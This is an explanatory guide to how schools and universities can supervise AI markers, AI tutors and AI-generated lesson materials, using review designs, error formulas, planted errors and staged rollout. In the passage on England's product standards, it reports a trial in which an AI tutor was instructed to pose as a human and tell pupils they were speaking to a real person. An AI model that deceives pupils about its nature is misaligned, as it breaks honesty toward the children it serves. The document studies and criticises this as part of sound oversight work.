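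The department should record the AI's mark, the final mark, the time the reviewer spent and the reason for any change. From these it can calculate the *override rate*, the share of AI marks that reviewers change. But the record has a serious gap, because it doesn't show whether a reviewer who leaves a 58 unchanged agreed with the AI or simply followed it. Nobody knows what she would have given the essay without seeing the AI's mark.

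### Human-first marking

In human-first marking, the marker reads the script and records a provisional mark and brief notes before seeing the AI's output. She can then keep or change her mark, giving a reason. If the two marks are far apart, the script goes to another person.

Jisc's description of dual marking mentions notes but not a provisional mark. Notes help the marker judge the AI's comments, but "good use of sources, weak ending" could describe either a 58 or a 64. The marker should also record a provisional mark, and the software should lock it before showing the AI's mark.

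This arrangement requires a person to read everything, so it can save time only on writing the feedback, though that could still be a substantial amount. Suppose a lecturer reads 250 words a minute and composes feedback at 25 words a minute. A 1,500-word essay then takes six minutes to read, and 200 words of feedback take eight minutes to write. If she instead spends one minute on notes and two on correcting the AI's draft, she saves five minutes per essay. These figures are guesses, but a department can easily time its own staff.

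Human-first marking fails when the first mark isn't a real judgement. A tired marker could enter 60 for every essay to unlock the AI's output, then adopt whatever mark it gives. This would show up as a narrow cluster of provisional marks, followed by large moves towards the AI's marks.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, measures such moves by comparing the first judgement, the AI's suggestion and the final judgement:

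anchoring = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Suppose a lecturer first gives an essay 64 and the AI gives it 58. If she settles on 61, she has moved 3 marks and is still 3 away from the AI, so the result is 3 ÷ (3 + 3) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she stayed at 64 and 1 if she adopted the 58. (If her first mark and the AI's are identical and she keeps it, the measure is undefined, and the department should leave that script out.)

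A high figure isn't necessarily bad, because the AI's mark may reflect a page she missed. To find out whether the moves help, the department needs an agreed mark for some of the scripts. It can then count how often the AI was wrong and the marker, who was right at first, ended up with a wrong final mark.

*Stuck on Suggestions* divides this count by the total number of AI-assisted judgements, which gives a reassuringly small figure when the AI is usually right. Suppose a marker checks 1,000 scripts. In 60 of them, her first mark was right and the AI's was wrong, and in 9 of those 60 she ended up with a wrong mark. That is 0.9 per cent of all scripts, but 15 per cent of the cases where the AI could have misled her. The 15 per cent is a better measure of the quality of the check.

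### Reviewing only the flagged scripts

An option that takes less staff time is to let the AI's mark stand on most scripts and have people mark those where it seems most likely to be wrong. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) proposes that the system flag uncertain, inconsistent or incomplete results for a person to review. A department could also flag scripts close to a grade boundary and those that two models mark differently. Reviewers should mark the flagged scripts before seeing the AI's marks, because those marks are the least reliable.

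Flagging is the weak point, because a reviewer who sees only flagged scripts never sees a wrong mark that the AI gave confidently. Williamson warns that an AI's stated confidence doesn't necessarily match its accuracy. Marking a script repeatedly may not help much either, because a model can give the same wrong mark every time, as OPRAISE's and AlGhamdi's consistency figures suggest. The records of the flagged scripts can look excellent while these errors go unnoticed.

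People can find such errors by also marking a random sample of the unflagged scripts. Suppose the AI flags 200 of 1,000 scripts, and a lecturer marks a random 100 of the other 800 and finds four wrong AI marks. The best estimate is that 32 of the 800 marks are wrong, but with a sample of this size the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 80.

Williamson also questions whether it is fair for people to mark some scripts and AI to mark others, since the two groups of students face slightly different standards in practice, except on questions with objectively right answers. The department should therefore check whether certain students, such as those writing in a second language, get flagged more often. When marks have serious consequences, leaving the unflagged scripts to AI also raises a legal problem, because no person has made the decision. Ofqual's rule excludes this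 arrangement for the qualifications it regulates.

### Random samples

Random samples are most useful for finding a fault that affects most of the class. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) gives an example from a university exam on computer vision. Adding a short instruction to grade strictly caused 14 of 17 openly available models to differ from the human marks by an average of at least 8 marks out of 35. Three of the 14 stopped grading altogether. Anybody who read ten of those scripts would have realised something was wrong.

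Checking a sample takes little staff time, and the amount is predictable because the department chooses the sample size. But the department may read too much into a clean result. If a lecturer checks 50 scripts out of 1,000 and finds no wrong marks, the true error rate could still be as high as 6 per cent, which would mean 60 students with wrong marks. The lecturer may also miss errors in the sample, particularly if she can see the AI's marks as she reads, so sampling works best if she marks the scripts first.

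Before marking starts, the department should decide what it will do if the sample contains errors. It might agree to re-mark every script if more than two in 50 sampled marks are wrong. Without such a rule, staff who find four wrong marks the day before results are due will be tempted to correct those four and release the rest. The department should also record how it drew the sample, the AI and human marks for each sampled script, and what it did after each error. If the records showed that staff repeatedly found errors but never extended the check, the department would know that the sampling had become a formality.

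### AI as a check on human marks

ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, describes AI in this role as "a second pair of eyes", with a human always deciding the final mark. Because a person still marks every script, the first round of marking takes as long as before. The arrangement could save time if it replaced routine second marking, because the second person would read only the scripts on which the marker and the AI differ widely.

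The arrangement can't catch an error that the marker and the AI both make. It may also waste effort on the best and worst scripts. In several essay studies, AI pulled marks towards the middle, so an essay that deserves 80 might get 67 from the AI and go to a second reader needlessly. Examiners who dislike having their marks queried might also give safer marks to avoid it.

Williamson notes that the second reader needs enough confidence to decide between the two marks. Ideally, the second reader should mark the script without seeing either. The department can then record how often the second reader agrees with the first marker and how often with the AI. If the second reader nearly always sides with the first marker, the check is taking up time and achieving little. The department should also send a few undisputed scripts to a second reader, to find problems that comparing the two marks doesn't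 reveal.

Williamson also mentions averaging the two marks. This is easy, but it builds the AI's bias into the result. An essay that a lecturer marks at 72 and the AI at 66 would get 69, just below the usual threshold for a first. The AI could instead mark some criteria, such as spelling, while a person marks the rest. That could save time, but Williamson warns that the two might reward the same strength twice.

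### Appeal to a person

If staff check marks only on appeal, checking takes almost no staff time until a student appeals. Suppose 80 marks out of 1,000 are wrong and half of those are too low. If one in four of the students marked too low appeals, staff will review ten of the wrong marks. Even if they correct all ten, the other 70 will stand.

The students who appeal may not be the ones with the strongest cases. They are probably more confident, or better informed about the procedure. A low appeal rate can therefore mean that the marks are good, that students don't know they can appeal, or that they don't think it is worth trying.

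The department should record who appeals, how long a decision takes, and how often the mark changes. It should also have someone re-mark a random sample of scripts from students who didn't appeal. If those marks change nearly as often as the appealed ones, some students who would benefit from an appeal aren't making one.

The person who hears the appeal can be anchored too, so she should mark the script before seeing the AI's mark. For an English university, the notes she makes at that stage are also good evidence that an expert made an academic judgement. Dickinson reports that the Office of the Independent Adjudicator's draft new scheme describes academic judgement as a decision that only someone with the appropriate expertise can make.

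### How many wrong marks remain

A simple formula makes it possible to compare these arrangements:

errors left = N × e × (1 − f × c)

*N* is the number of scripts, and *e* is the share that the AI marks wrongly. *f* is the share of those wrong marks that reach a reviewer, and *c* is the share of the wrong marks reaching a reviewer that the reviewer corrects. The department has to define "wrong" first, for instance as more than five marks away from the mark two experienced markers would agree on.

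Suppose there are 1,000 scripts and the AI gets 8 per cent of them wrong, which makes 80 wrong marks. If reviewers see all the scripts AI-first and catch 40 per cent of the errors, 80 × (1 − 1 × 0.4) = 48 wrong marks remain. At two minutes a script, the check takes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. All the values in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the formula works:

| Arrangement | *f* | *c* | Minutes per script reviewed | Wrong marks left | Hours |
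|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first, every script | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 48 | 33 |
| Human-first, every script | 1 | 0.85 | 6 | 12 | 100 |
| Human-first, flagged fifth | 0.6 | 0.85 | 6 | 39 | 20 |
| Human-first, random tenth | 0.1 | 0.85 | 6 | 73 | 10 |

Human-first marking of every script leaves by far the fewest errors, but takes three times as long as AI-first review. Reviewing only the flagged fifth takes less time than AI-first review and leaves fewer errors, because checking 200 scripts carefully catches more errors than checking 1,000 quickly. That advantage in accuracy requires the flagged fifth to contain at least 47 per cent of the wrong marks. If it contained only 30 per cent, 60 wrong marks would remain.

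A department could combine two of the arrangements by marking the flagged fifth and a random 100 of the other scripts, all human-first. That would take 30 hours, slightly less than AI-first review, and leave about 36 wrong marks. The random sample would also show how many errors the flags were missing.

These quantities have rarely been measured. The closest estimate of *c* comes from the Greek experiment, where teachers who thought the grade came from AI removed, on average, 47 per cent of a harsh error and 39 per cent of a generous one. These figures are close to the assumed 40 per cent, but they aren't the same quantity, because an average of 40 per cent could mean that two teachers in five corrected the grade completely or that every teacher moved it two-fifths of the way. No comparable measurement supports the 85 per cent for human-first marking, which is probably the most doubtful number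 in the table.

The assumed error rate may be far too low for essays. In the OPRAISE study, the AI and human marks fell in different degree classes for 37 per cent of the Cambridge essays, and for more at the other two universities. Not all of those disagreements were AI errors, but if *e* were 37 per cent, AI-first review would leave 222 wrong marks and human-first marking about 56. The flagged fifth couldn't contain 60 per cent of the 370 errors, because that would be 222 scripts and only 200 are flagged. Even if every flagged script had a wrong mark, 200 wrong marks would remain. No selective check is good enough for an AI marker that inaccurate.

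The times in the table also need checking. A marker can read about 500 words in two minutes, or about 1,500 in six, but that leaves no time to think or write. The table therefore suits short answers better than long essays.

The formula also leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. If they wrongly change 2 per cent of the 920 marks that were right, they add 18 errors, bringing the total to 66 for AI-first review and 30 for human-first marking. This matters most where the AI is accurate. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, the best AI configuration had an average error of 1.64 marks out of 35, while two human graders differed by 2.61. A reviewer who overruled that system whenever she disagreed with it could easily make the marks worse.

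### Signs of token review

The formula is only as accurate as the value of *c*, which a department can measure with *planted errors*. Someone takes scripts with well-established marks, attaches a wrong AI mark to each, and mixes them into the batch. Reviewers should know that this happens but not which scripts are involved. Old scripts are safest because a planted mark can't accidentally reach a current student.

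The errors should include marks that are too high and marks that are too low, since the Greek teachers handled harsh and generous grades differently. Some should fall near grade boundaries. They should also be realistic in size, because a reviewer who notices a mark of 12 on a brilliant essay may still miss a mark of 61 on one that deserves 68.

A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of *c*. If reviewers catch 8 out of 20, the best estimate is 40 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent. It therefore makes sense to combine results from several reviewers or rounds of marking, and it would be unfair to judge one lecturer on three planted scripts.

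The override rate is quicker to calculate and can reveal a bad check on its own. If the trial found that the AI gets 8 per cent of scripts wrong, and reviewers change only 1 per cent of its marks, they can't be catching more than one wrong mark in eight. A rate of 8 per cent wouldn't show that the check works, because reviewers may be changing the wrong marks. The size of the changes also matters, because a reviewer who often moves a mark by one or two but never across a grade boundary may be making small adjustments to look diligent.

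The time spent on each script can show that a reviewer could not have read the work. A lecturer who approves 120 essays in ten minutes has spent an average of five seconds on each. For a 500-word answer, anything much under two minutes is worth querying, though some people read quickly and some answers are obviously blank or off-topic. Long times are weaker evidence that the reviewer read the work, since a script can stay open on the screen while the reviewer does something else. A steady fall in reading time over an afternoon suggests that the batch is too big.

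Staff may reasonably see all this as surveillance, so the department should tell them what it records and why. If most reviewers miss the planted errors, the most likely cause is too little time or a screen that shows the AI's mark too early. The department can fix either without disciplining anyone.

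## Supervising AI tutors and AI-made lesson materials

A school can hold AI-generated marks until somebody checks them, but a pupil who asks an AI tutor why her answer is wrong expects a reply within seconds, and several of her classmates may be asking at the same time. Nobody can read every message carefully at that speed, so the school has to decide which messages a person will read, and whether before or after the pupil does. It has four main options, which it can combine.

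| Arrangement | What the supervisor sees | Time to act | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each message | Every AI draft, before the pupil sees it | Seconds | Errors that a rushed supervisor overlooks |
| AI advises a human tutor | The pupil's messages and the AI's suggestions | As long as the pupil will wait | Bad suggestions that the tutor adopts |
| A teacher watches a dashboard with alerts | Summaries, usage figures and flagged messages | Minutes, after the pupil has read the message | Anything the software doesn't recognise as a problem |
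| Someone samples transcripts afterwards | A few whole conversations | Days | Everything in the unread conversations |

### Approving every message

The best-known trial of message-by-message approval ran in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested LearnLM, a Google model with extra training for teaching, on Eedi's maths platform. Of the 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, 91 received a pre-written hint whenever they got the first multiple-choice question in a unit wrong. The other 74 had a text chat with a tutor instead. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether one of 17 experienced teachers wrote the messages alone or approved, edited or replaced each message that LearnLM drafted.

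| Share of pupils who then answered correctly | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question left in the unit, including that one | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The bottom row is the most interesting because pupils answered that question without fresh help. The estimated advantage over human tutors was 5.5 points, but the plausible range runs from a 1.4-point disadvantage to a 12.4-point advantage. The result also covers only the next topic on the same day, so it is weak evidence of what pupils remembered in July.

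Having tutors approve AI drafts saves only a modest amount of labour. After the trial, six of the tutors worked through simulated sessions with colleagues playing the pupils. They could handle 3.5 conversations at once when LearnLM drafted the messages, against 2.3 on their own, but each conversation took longer. The LearnLM Team estimates that a tutor would get through 41 sessions an hour instead of 35, and that the cost per session would fall by about 14 per cent. At that rate, with about eight drafts per session, a tutor has 11 seconds for each draft, including the time to read what the pupil wrote. If all 30 pupils in a class needed help at once, the school would need eight or nine tutors.

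### What approval rates leave out

The tutors approved 74.4 per cent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4 per cent counting those where they changed only one or two characters. But a pupil's experience depends on the whole conversation, and in a typical session of eight drafts, a tutor changed about two. If the changes were spread randomly, roughly nine sessions in ten included at least one. The changes were probably more clustered, which would make that share lower. The approval rate therefore does not show that three-quarters of the supervision was unnecessary.

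Tiny edits can also matter. Most of them removed an emoji, but in one draft the tutor corrected the highest common factor of 6 and 9 from 2 to 3. The 76.4 per cent includes this edit because it changed only one character.

The trial's error count is similarly hard to interpret. The LearnLM Team reports no harmful content and only five factual errors, or 0.1 per cent of all drafts. But the review it describes covers only the 926 drafts that tutors changed. If a tutor with 11 seconds available approved a wrong explanation, the review would have missed it. A high approval rate could come from either an excellent AI tutor or a supervisor who had stopped reading the drafts.

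We also don't know whether the edits helped. The Mr Barton Maths Podcast suggests that LearnLM did better on new topics because it kept asking questions where a busy human tutor would interrupt. Yet the supervisors' most common reason for editing, in 44 per cent of cases, was pace, typically to let a pupil move on after a right answer. The edits may have removed some of the questioning that made LearnLM effective. But tutors said that pupils often got frustrated and lost interest, and more questions would not help a pupil who had given up.

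The trial measured what AI adds to a human tutor. It had no unsupervised LearnLM group, which would be needed to measure the effect of the tutor's supervision. Eedi's second trial has the same gap. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) describes four groups: one with static content, one with human tutors, and two with AI tutors that have different amounts of information about the pupil. According to Eedi's *Launched*, the trial involves 1,525 pupils in ten schools, and a person reviews every AI message in both AI groups. The trial should give a much better estimate of learning, because each pupil stays in one group throughout and takes an independent maths test. Eedi promised results for summer 2026, but none seem to be public yet.

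A school that can't run a trial could still ask other teachers to rate 100 drafts and the versions that tutors sent, without telling them which is which. It could also plant wrong drafts in practice sessions, just as a department can plant wrong marks.

### Advising a human tutor

When AI advises the tutor, the pupil talks only to a person. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested this in spring 2024 with an American company that tutors by text chat. During a maths session, the tutor could press a button to see three replies suggested by a language model, which imitated how experienced teachers reason about pupils' mistakes. The tutor could edit a suggestion, ask for another or ignore them all.

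Of the 783 tutors, 388 were randomly chosen to get the tool. Together, the tutors taught 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 who had been performing below grade level. Pupils whose tutor had access were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short test at the end of a lesson, and 9 points more likely if the tutor had a low rating beforehand. Tutors with the tool asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year.

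These effects came from light use, with tutors clicking on the tool only about once per session on average. Wang and colleagues originally planned to measure year-end maths scores, but pupils moved between tutors with and without the tool, so the team relied on the lesson tests instead. They roughly estimate that a full year of use would raise year-end scores by a tiny amount, 0.024 standard deviations.

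The tutor can consider a suggestion for as long as the pupil will wait, and has information the model lacks, such as what the class did last week. The main risk is that weaker tutors gain most from the suggestions but are probably also the worst at spotting bad ones. Even so, the evidence for human tutoring with AI support is better than for AI that talks to pupils directly. The National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, rates AI-supported human tutoring as potentially at least as effective as ordinary tutoring, and the effectiveness of AI-only tutoring as unknown.

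### Dashboards and alerts

Most schools can't afford a tutor for every three or four pupils, so one teacher usually oversees a whole class using AI. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week pilot in which 21 teachers in Washington state used an AI system with more than 600 pupils. The teachers wrote the AI's instructions and could try the tool as a pupil would. They could join a pupil's live conversation with the AI during class, and afterwards read summaries of common questions and misconceptions for one pupil or the whole class.

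Teachers rated the class summaries among the most helpful features and said that these saved hours of reading. These are teachers' own reports, and some of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the tool. The pilot didn't establish how many misconceptions the summaries missed, and a teacher who reads only the summary can't tell whether it missed any.

Alerts work best for problems that software can recognise from the words alone, such as a mention of self-harm. Even then, most alerts can be false when the problem is rare. Suppose pupils have 10,000 conversations in a term and 20 of them contain something a safeguarding lead should know. A system that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will produce 18 real alerts and about 100 false ones. Staff who find that five alerts in six are false may start to dismiss them unread. If the school makes the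 system less sensitive, it will miss more of the 20.

Bad teaching is harder to flag than false or harmful content. LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* describes a girl who stumbled over the word "usually" while reading to an AI tutor called Amira. The tutor had her repeat the word and spend time on its definition. Her mother said the girl knew what it meant but hadn't decoded the letters. An ordinary alert wouldn't have gone off, because nothing in the exchange was false or harmful, but an adult beside her would have noticed the problem.

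The most common problem may be that pupils don't use the tutor at all. In a study cited by the National Student Support Accelerator, 41 per cent of 181,000 students with access to a maths practice platform never logged on, and only 5 per cent reached the recommended 30 minutes a week. A teacher should therefore first check which pupils are missing from the dashboard.

### Reading transcripts afterwards

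A person who reads a whole conversation the next day can see problems that a live supervisor can't, such as an explanation that was accurate at every step but never addressed the pupil's mistake. By then the pupil has already seen the message, but a teacher can still reteach the topic. Because of the delay, sampling conversations is unsuitable as the only safeguard against urgent risks, such as a pupil in distress.

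Most conversations in a random sample will be satisfactory, so it makes sense to also read some where a problem is more likely. These include conversations where the pupil asked the same thing three times, left abruptly, or got the next question wrong after the AI had praised her understanding. The reader should look at these separately and use only the random sample to estimate how often things go wrong overall, because the added conversations will make the tutor seem worse than it is.

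### Supervised and unsupervised tutoring in 2026

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials that come closest to a direct comparison. Young pupils in two American school districts used an AI reading tutor either independently or in a small group with a human tutor. The human tutors, who were after-school staff in one district and middle-school students in the other, encouraged the pupils and fixed technical problems, but didn't teach reading or approve the AI's messages.

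| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils with a human tutor / without | 84 / 90 | 36 / 145 |
| Share of pupils without one who ever used the AI | 60.7% | 53.3% |
| Their average use per week | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Extra use per week with a human tutor | 1 minute | 4.4 minutes |
| Extra stories read with a human tutor | 71% | 80% |

Use of the tutor rose even though check-ins and reflection took up about half of each supervised session. Reading scores didn't improve, which isn't surprising because the extra use came to roughly 22 minutes over the whole trial in District A and 98 minutes in District B, while the provider recommended 30 minutes every week. Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that the results don't necessarily mean AI tutoring doesn't work, since pupils never got close to the necessary amount.

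These trials test whether having an adult or older student in the room gets children to use the software, so they can't show whether checking messages makes the tutoring safer or more accurate. A school may need both kinds of supervision. Among pupils left to work independently, those who used the AI tended to be higher achievers, so the case for having someone in the room is strongest for struggling readers.

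Older and more motivated learners may need less help. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring by text, human tutoring by live video and no tutoring for people preparing for the GRE, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors. The AI tutors worked from two prompts, apparently without anyone approving their messages. But an unsupervised tutor that suits adults studying for an admissions test could still fail with a seven-year-old. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found strong causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 papers, and none of those 20 measured effects on pupils in American schools.

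### England's product safety standards

England plans to trial AI tutoring on a large scale. Ministers say it could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged children a year, but Chantler-Hicks (2026) reports in *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* that it isn't clear how closely human teachers and tutors will be involved. If they aren't closely involved, the software's own safeguards will matter a great deal.

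The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) describes what the government expects of those safeguards. These product safety standards are guidance, mainly for suppliers, though some overlap with legal duties. They first appeared in January 2025, and the latest version, dated 19 January 2026, added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

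For monitoring and alerts, the standards expect a product that pupils use to:

- record what pupils type and what the system replies
- alert a local supervisor when a pupil reaches or looks for harmful content, or discloses something that suggests a safeguarding problem
- hold confirmed contact details for the school's safeguarding lead before anyone can activate it, and send high-risk alerts within an agreed time
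- look for signs of distress, such as mentions of self-harm or a jump in night-time use, and direct the pupil to human help
- show teachers how long each pupil uses it, and report in a form that non-experts can understand.

The standards set no limit on how many real problems alerts may miss or how many false alarms they may raise. They also leave the "agreed" time to the school and supplier, who need to decide what happens to an alert at 11pm on a Saturday. Before pupils get access, somebody should enter a few invented disclosures, including misspelt and indirect ones, and time how long the safeguarding lead takes to hear about them.

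The section on cognitive development is meant to stop the software from doing the pupil's thinking, because pupils who get answers from an unrestricted chatbot can do worse once they lose it. By default, a product should give hints or partial steps first, and the full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt". Switching from a coaching mode to one that gives answers more freely should take some effort or need a teacher's approval. The product should also report how often pupils ask it to do the work for them and how often it does. It should look for signs such as pasted text, clicks on a button that reveals the solution, and requests to generate the whole answer.

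These are sensible defaults, but the reports will contain mistakes. A pupil who drafts an answer in a word processor and pastes it in looks as if she copied it, and one who retypes an answer from another chatbot on her phone looks diligent. Software may struggle to tell a genuine attempt from a random guess. A teacher should treat a high figure as a reason to ask the pupil to explain her answer, rather than as proof that she hasn't done the work.

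Under the standards, suppliers should also avoid giving products names, characters or phrases that make them seem like people, except in short, clearly marked role play. The 2025 LearnLM trial would have trouble meeting this requirement. Its designers instructed the model to pose as a named tutor and hide that it was a bot, and supplied a reply reminding rude pupils that they were speaking to a real person. Pupils had consented knowing that tutors might use AI. The reply was partly true while a teacher approved every message, but it would be a lie if the model worked without the teacher.

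Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspects that many tools already in schools don't yet meet the new standards. A school should therefore ask the supplier to demonstrate each feature rather than accept a general statement that the product complies.

### Checking AI-made lesson materials

Teachers can read lesson materials before the class does, so the main question is whether checking uses up the time that AI saves. Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, ran a ten-week randomised trial with 259 science teachers of Years 7 and 8 in 68 English schools. Teachers in half of the schools used ChatGPT with a short guide, and the rest avoided generative AI. The Education Endowment Foundation, which funded the trial, reports in its summary of the same name that the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week on preparation and the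 other group 81.5, a saving of 25.3 minutes or 31 per cent. An expert panel that didn't know which resources involved ChatGPT found no sign of a difference in quality.

This is good evidence that teachers can save time. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT's accuracy, because the panel presumably saw resources that teachers had already selected and corrected. Neither the time saved nor the panel's ratings show how many errors were in the raw drafts. The saving is also small enough that five extra minutes of checking for each of five lessons would cancel it.

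A tool that draws on trusted material might need less checking. Aila, from the publicly funded Oak National Academy, finds similar lessons in Oak's own library and uses them to write new ones. Oak quotes a teacher who has "faith" in Aila for this reason. The teacher has a point, but the language model still writes new text and can introduce a mistake that wasn't in the original, which teachers could miss because they trust the library. The Education Endowment Foundation has run a trial of Aila with teachers of Years 3 to 6, and Schools Week's *Schools wanted for AI lesson planning trial* gave autumn 2026 as the date for results.

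A short routine can catch most of the errors that matter:

1. Answer every question before looking at the AI's answer key. If a quiz asks which gas plants give out when they respire and the key says oxygen, a teacher who reads the key first may think of photosynthesis and nod. One who answers first will write carbon dioxide.
2. Check names, dates, figures, quotations and definitions against a textbook or another reliable source. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure doesn't count.
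3. Compare the material with what the class has learned and what the course requires. An accurate worksheet can still use a method that pupils won't meet until next year.
4. Look at diagrams, units and examples separately, because it is easy to skim past them when the text reads well.
5. Correct the saved file as well as the printed copy, and tell colleagues about the error.

The routine should be stricter for materials that people will reuse. A mistake in Friday's worksheet affects one class, and the teacher can correct it on Monday. A second teacher should check a question bank that the whole department will use for years, or a model answer that will guide an AI marker.

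## Planning the introduction in stages

A department that has tested an AI marker and arranged for people to check it still has to decide where to use it first and when to expand its use. In a staged introduction, the department first uses AI where mistakes would do the least harm, and expands its use only after meeting a condition set in advance, called a *stage gate*. Each stage also needs a *stop rule*, which states what would end the stage early, and a way to return to human marking.

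The plan below is for a university department, but a school or exam board could follow it with small changes. Its limits are examples. A department should write down its own before seeing any results, because once it has paid for a licence, it will be tempted to accept whatever error rate it gets.

| Stage | Who could be harmed | Gate to the next stage | Stop rule | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
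| Problem and baseline | Nobody | A written problem and a full set of human figures | AI wouldn't address the cause of the problem | Marking hasn't changed |
| Shadow marking | Nobody through a mark, though data could leak | The AI stays within the limits for accuracy and bias in two marking rounds | A data breach, or large errors with no clear cause | The human marks stand |
| Formative use with review | Students who follow bad advice | No seriously misleading advice in 100 random pieces of reviewed feedback | The same bad advice reaches two students | Staff write all the feedback |
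| Low-stakes marks with a human decision | Students whose marker adopts a wrong AI mark | No serious error in the AI's own marks on 300 random scripts | One fault affects several final marks, or markers miss most planted errors | Staff hold the results and re-mark the batch without AI |
| Wider use with sampled review | Everyone whose script no person reads | None, but permission expires every year | The sample contains more serious errors than the limit allows | Trained markers re-mark the whole batch |

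### The problem and the baseline

A good starting point is a specific problem, such as feedback that arrives after students have begun their next essay. In *A School's Guide to Implementation*, Sharples, Eaton and Boughelaf warn schools against confusing a problem's visible effects with its causes, and against collecting evidence to support a decision they have already made. If feedback is late because three modules share a deadline, moving two of them to other dates is cheaper than buying an AI marker.

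The department then records at least one ordinary marking round, including the minutes spent on each script (with moderation and complaints), the days students wait for their marks, the gap between two human markers' marks, and the number of appeals. Staff should log their hours, because impressions of workload can mislead. In the survey Kenney reports, half of teachers felt that AI had lightened their workload, but only a third reported shorter hours. One in ten said it had added to their workload.

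The baseline should also include costs. In FE News' *New Jisc framework helps leaders make the right decisions on AI adoption*, Michael Webb, Jisc's director of AI, says that suppliers are moving from flat licence fees to charges based on use. A pilot that marks 50 scripts for a flat fee may therefore be a poor guide to the cost of marking 5,000.

The department also has to define a *serious error*. A useful definition is a mark that two experienced markers, after reading the script, both consider impossible to defend under the mark scheme. Counting every mark that is more than five out would be too strict, because human essay markers would fail that test very often. The bioscience study probably included a serious error, since Times Higher Education reports that an AI mark and a human mark for the same essay were 40 apart. The department should count serious errors in its human marks as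 well, so that it doesn't hold the AI to a standard its own staff don't meet.

### Shadow marking

In *shadow marking*, the AI marks real work, but staff use its marks only for comparison with human marks. The University of Portsmouth's *Can Copilot be your Wingman for Marking and Feedback?* describes a version in which the AI marked work that module leaders had already marked. Students could exclude their submissions and received none of the AI's marks or comments.

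Live scripts can reveal problems that old ones don't, such as unfamiliar questions, bad scans or a system that slows down on deadline day. Nobody should see the AI's marks until the human marks are final, because seeing them would anchor the human markers and inflate the agreement between the two. The department also needs a plan for when the comparison exposes a human mistake. It can't reasonably leave a student with a mark it knows is wrong, so another marker should read the script afresh and correct the mark through the usual procedure.

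Queen Mary University of London ran a shadow pilot with more than 200 engineering and materials science students in London and China. Queen Mary Academy's *EduMark AI* reports that AI grades were within 10 per cent of educators' grades, and that 40 lab reports took about 230 minutes to mark with AI and 610 without. Neither figure would justify using the AI's marks, because ten marks out of 100 can be a whole degree class and it isn't clear whether the 230 minutes include a careful check of the AI's output. The case for trying the AI's feedback is better, since 86 per cent of students rated it good or excellent.

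### Formative use with review

Students first see the AI's output as comments on formative work, which doesn't count towards their grade. Jisc recommends starting there because quicker feedback reaches students while they can still act on it. Students in Jisc's pilot also accepted AI more readily as a learning companion than as an assessor.

Staff can start by limiting the AI to a small part of the job. The University of Exeter's *Guidance on AI in Marking and Feedback* lets markers, with their department's agreement, use it to correct the grammar of feedback they have written, make the tone kinder or fit their notes to the marking criteria. Jisc seems to take a similar view. According to *Jisc’s pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback* (2026), a blog post by Student Voice AI, which sells survey analysis, Jisc's report of 3 November describes the strongest uses as bounded tasks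 such as expanding an educator's notes. In these tasks the educator has already made the judgement, so the AI's version should be fairly easy to check.

For high-stakes work, advice in Times Higher Education is to use AI only after educators have released their own marks and feedback. Students who opt in could then get extra comments from the AI. This saves no staff time, but it lets students compare the two sets of comments without risk to their marks.

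During this stage, staff record what they change in the AI's feedback and how long the review takes, and students report which comments they used. A lack of complaints is weak evidence of quality, because few students will complain about feedback on a practice essay. The department should also track how it uses any time it saves. Some institutions in Jisc's pilot used it for extra practice exercises, which may well help students but won't reduce anybody's hours.

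### Low-stakes marks with a human decision

The AI can then propose marks for work that counts for a small part of the grade, such as a lab report worth 5 per cent of a module. The marker records a provisional mark before seeing the AI's, then decides the final mark. Even a small contribution to a grade can change the department's legal duties, so somebody should check the rules before this stage starts.

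Before the next stage begins, two experienced markers should mark a random sample of scripts without seeing any earlier marks, then judge both the AI's own marks and the final ones. Checking only the final marks isn't enough, because a careful marker may have corrected every bad AI mark, and the next stage removes that marker from most scripts.

Few essay assignments would pass this gate on the results published so far. Short questions with clear answers might, but Queen Mary University of London's *AI for marking* recommends that universities keep using traditional rule-based software for quizzes and numeric problems. For many departments, the right decision may be to stay at this stage, with a person deciding every mark.

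### Wider use with sampled review

In the last stage, people mark only a random sample of scripts, and the rest keep the AI's marks. This change accounts for most of the staff time AI could save and most of the risk. An exam board can't do this for qualifications that Ofqual regulates, though it could use sampling to replace some second marking. A university would need the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

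Returning to human marking depends on having enough people who can still mark. Suppose 1,000 scripts take 15 minutes each. Ten trained markers could re-mark them all in about a week, working 25 hours each. Two markers would need 125 hours each and would probably miss the date for releasing results.

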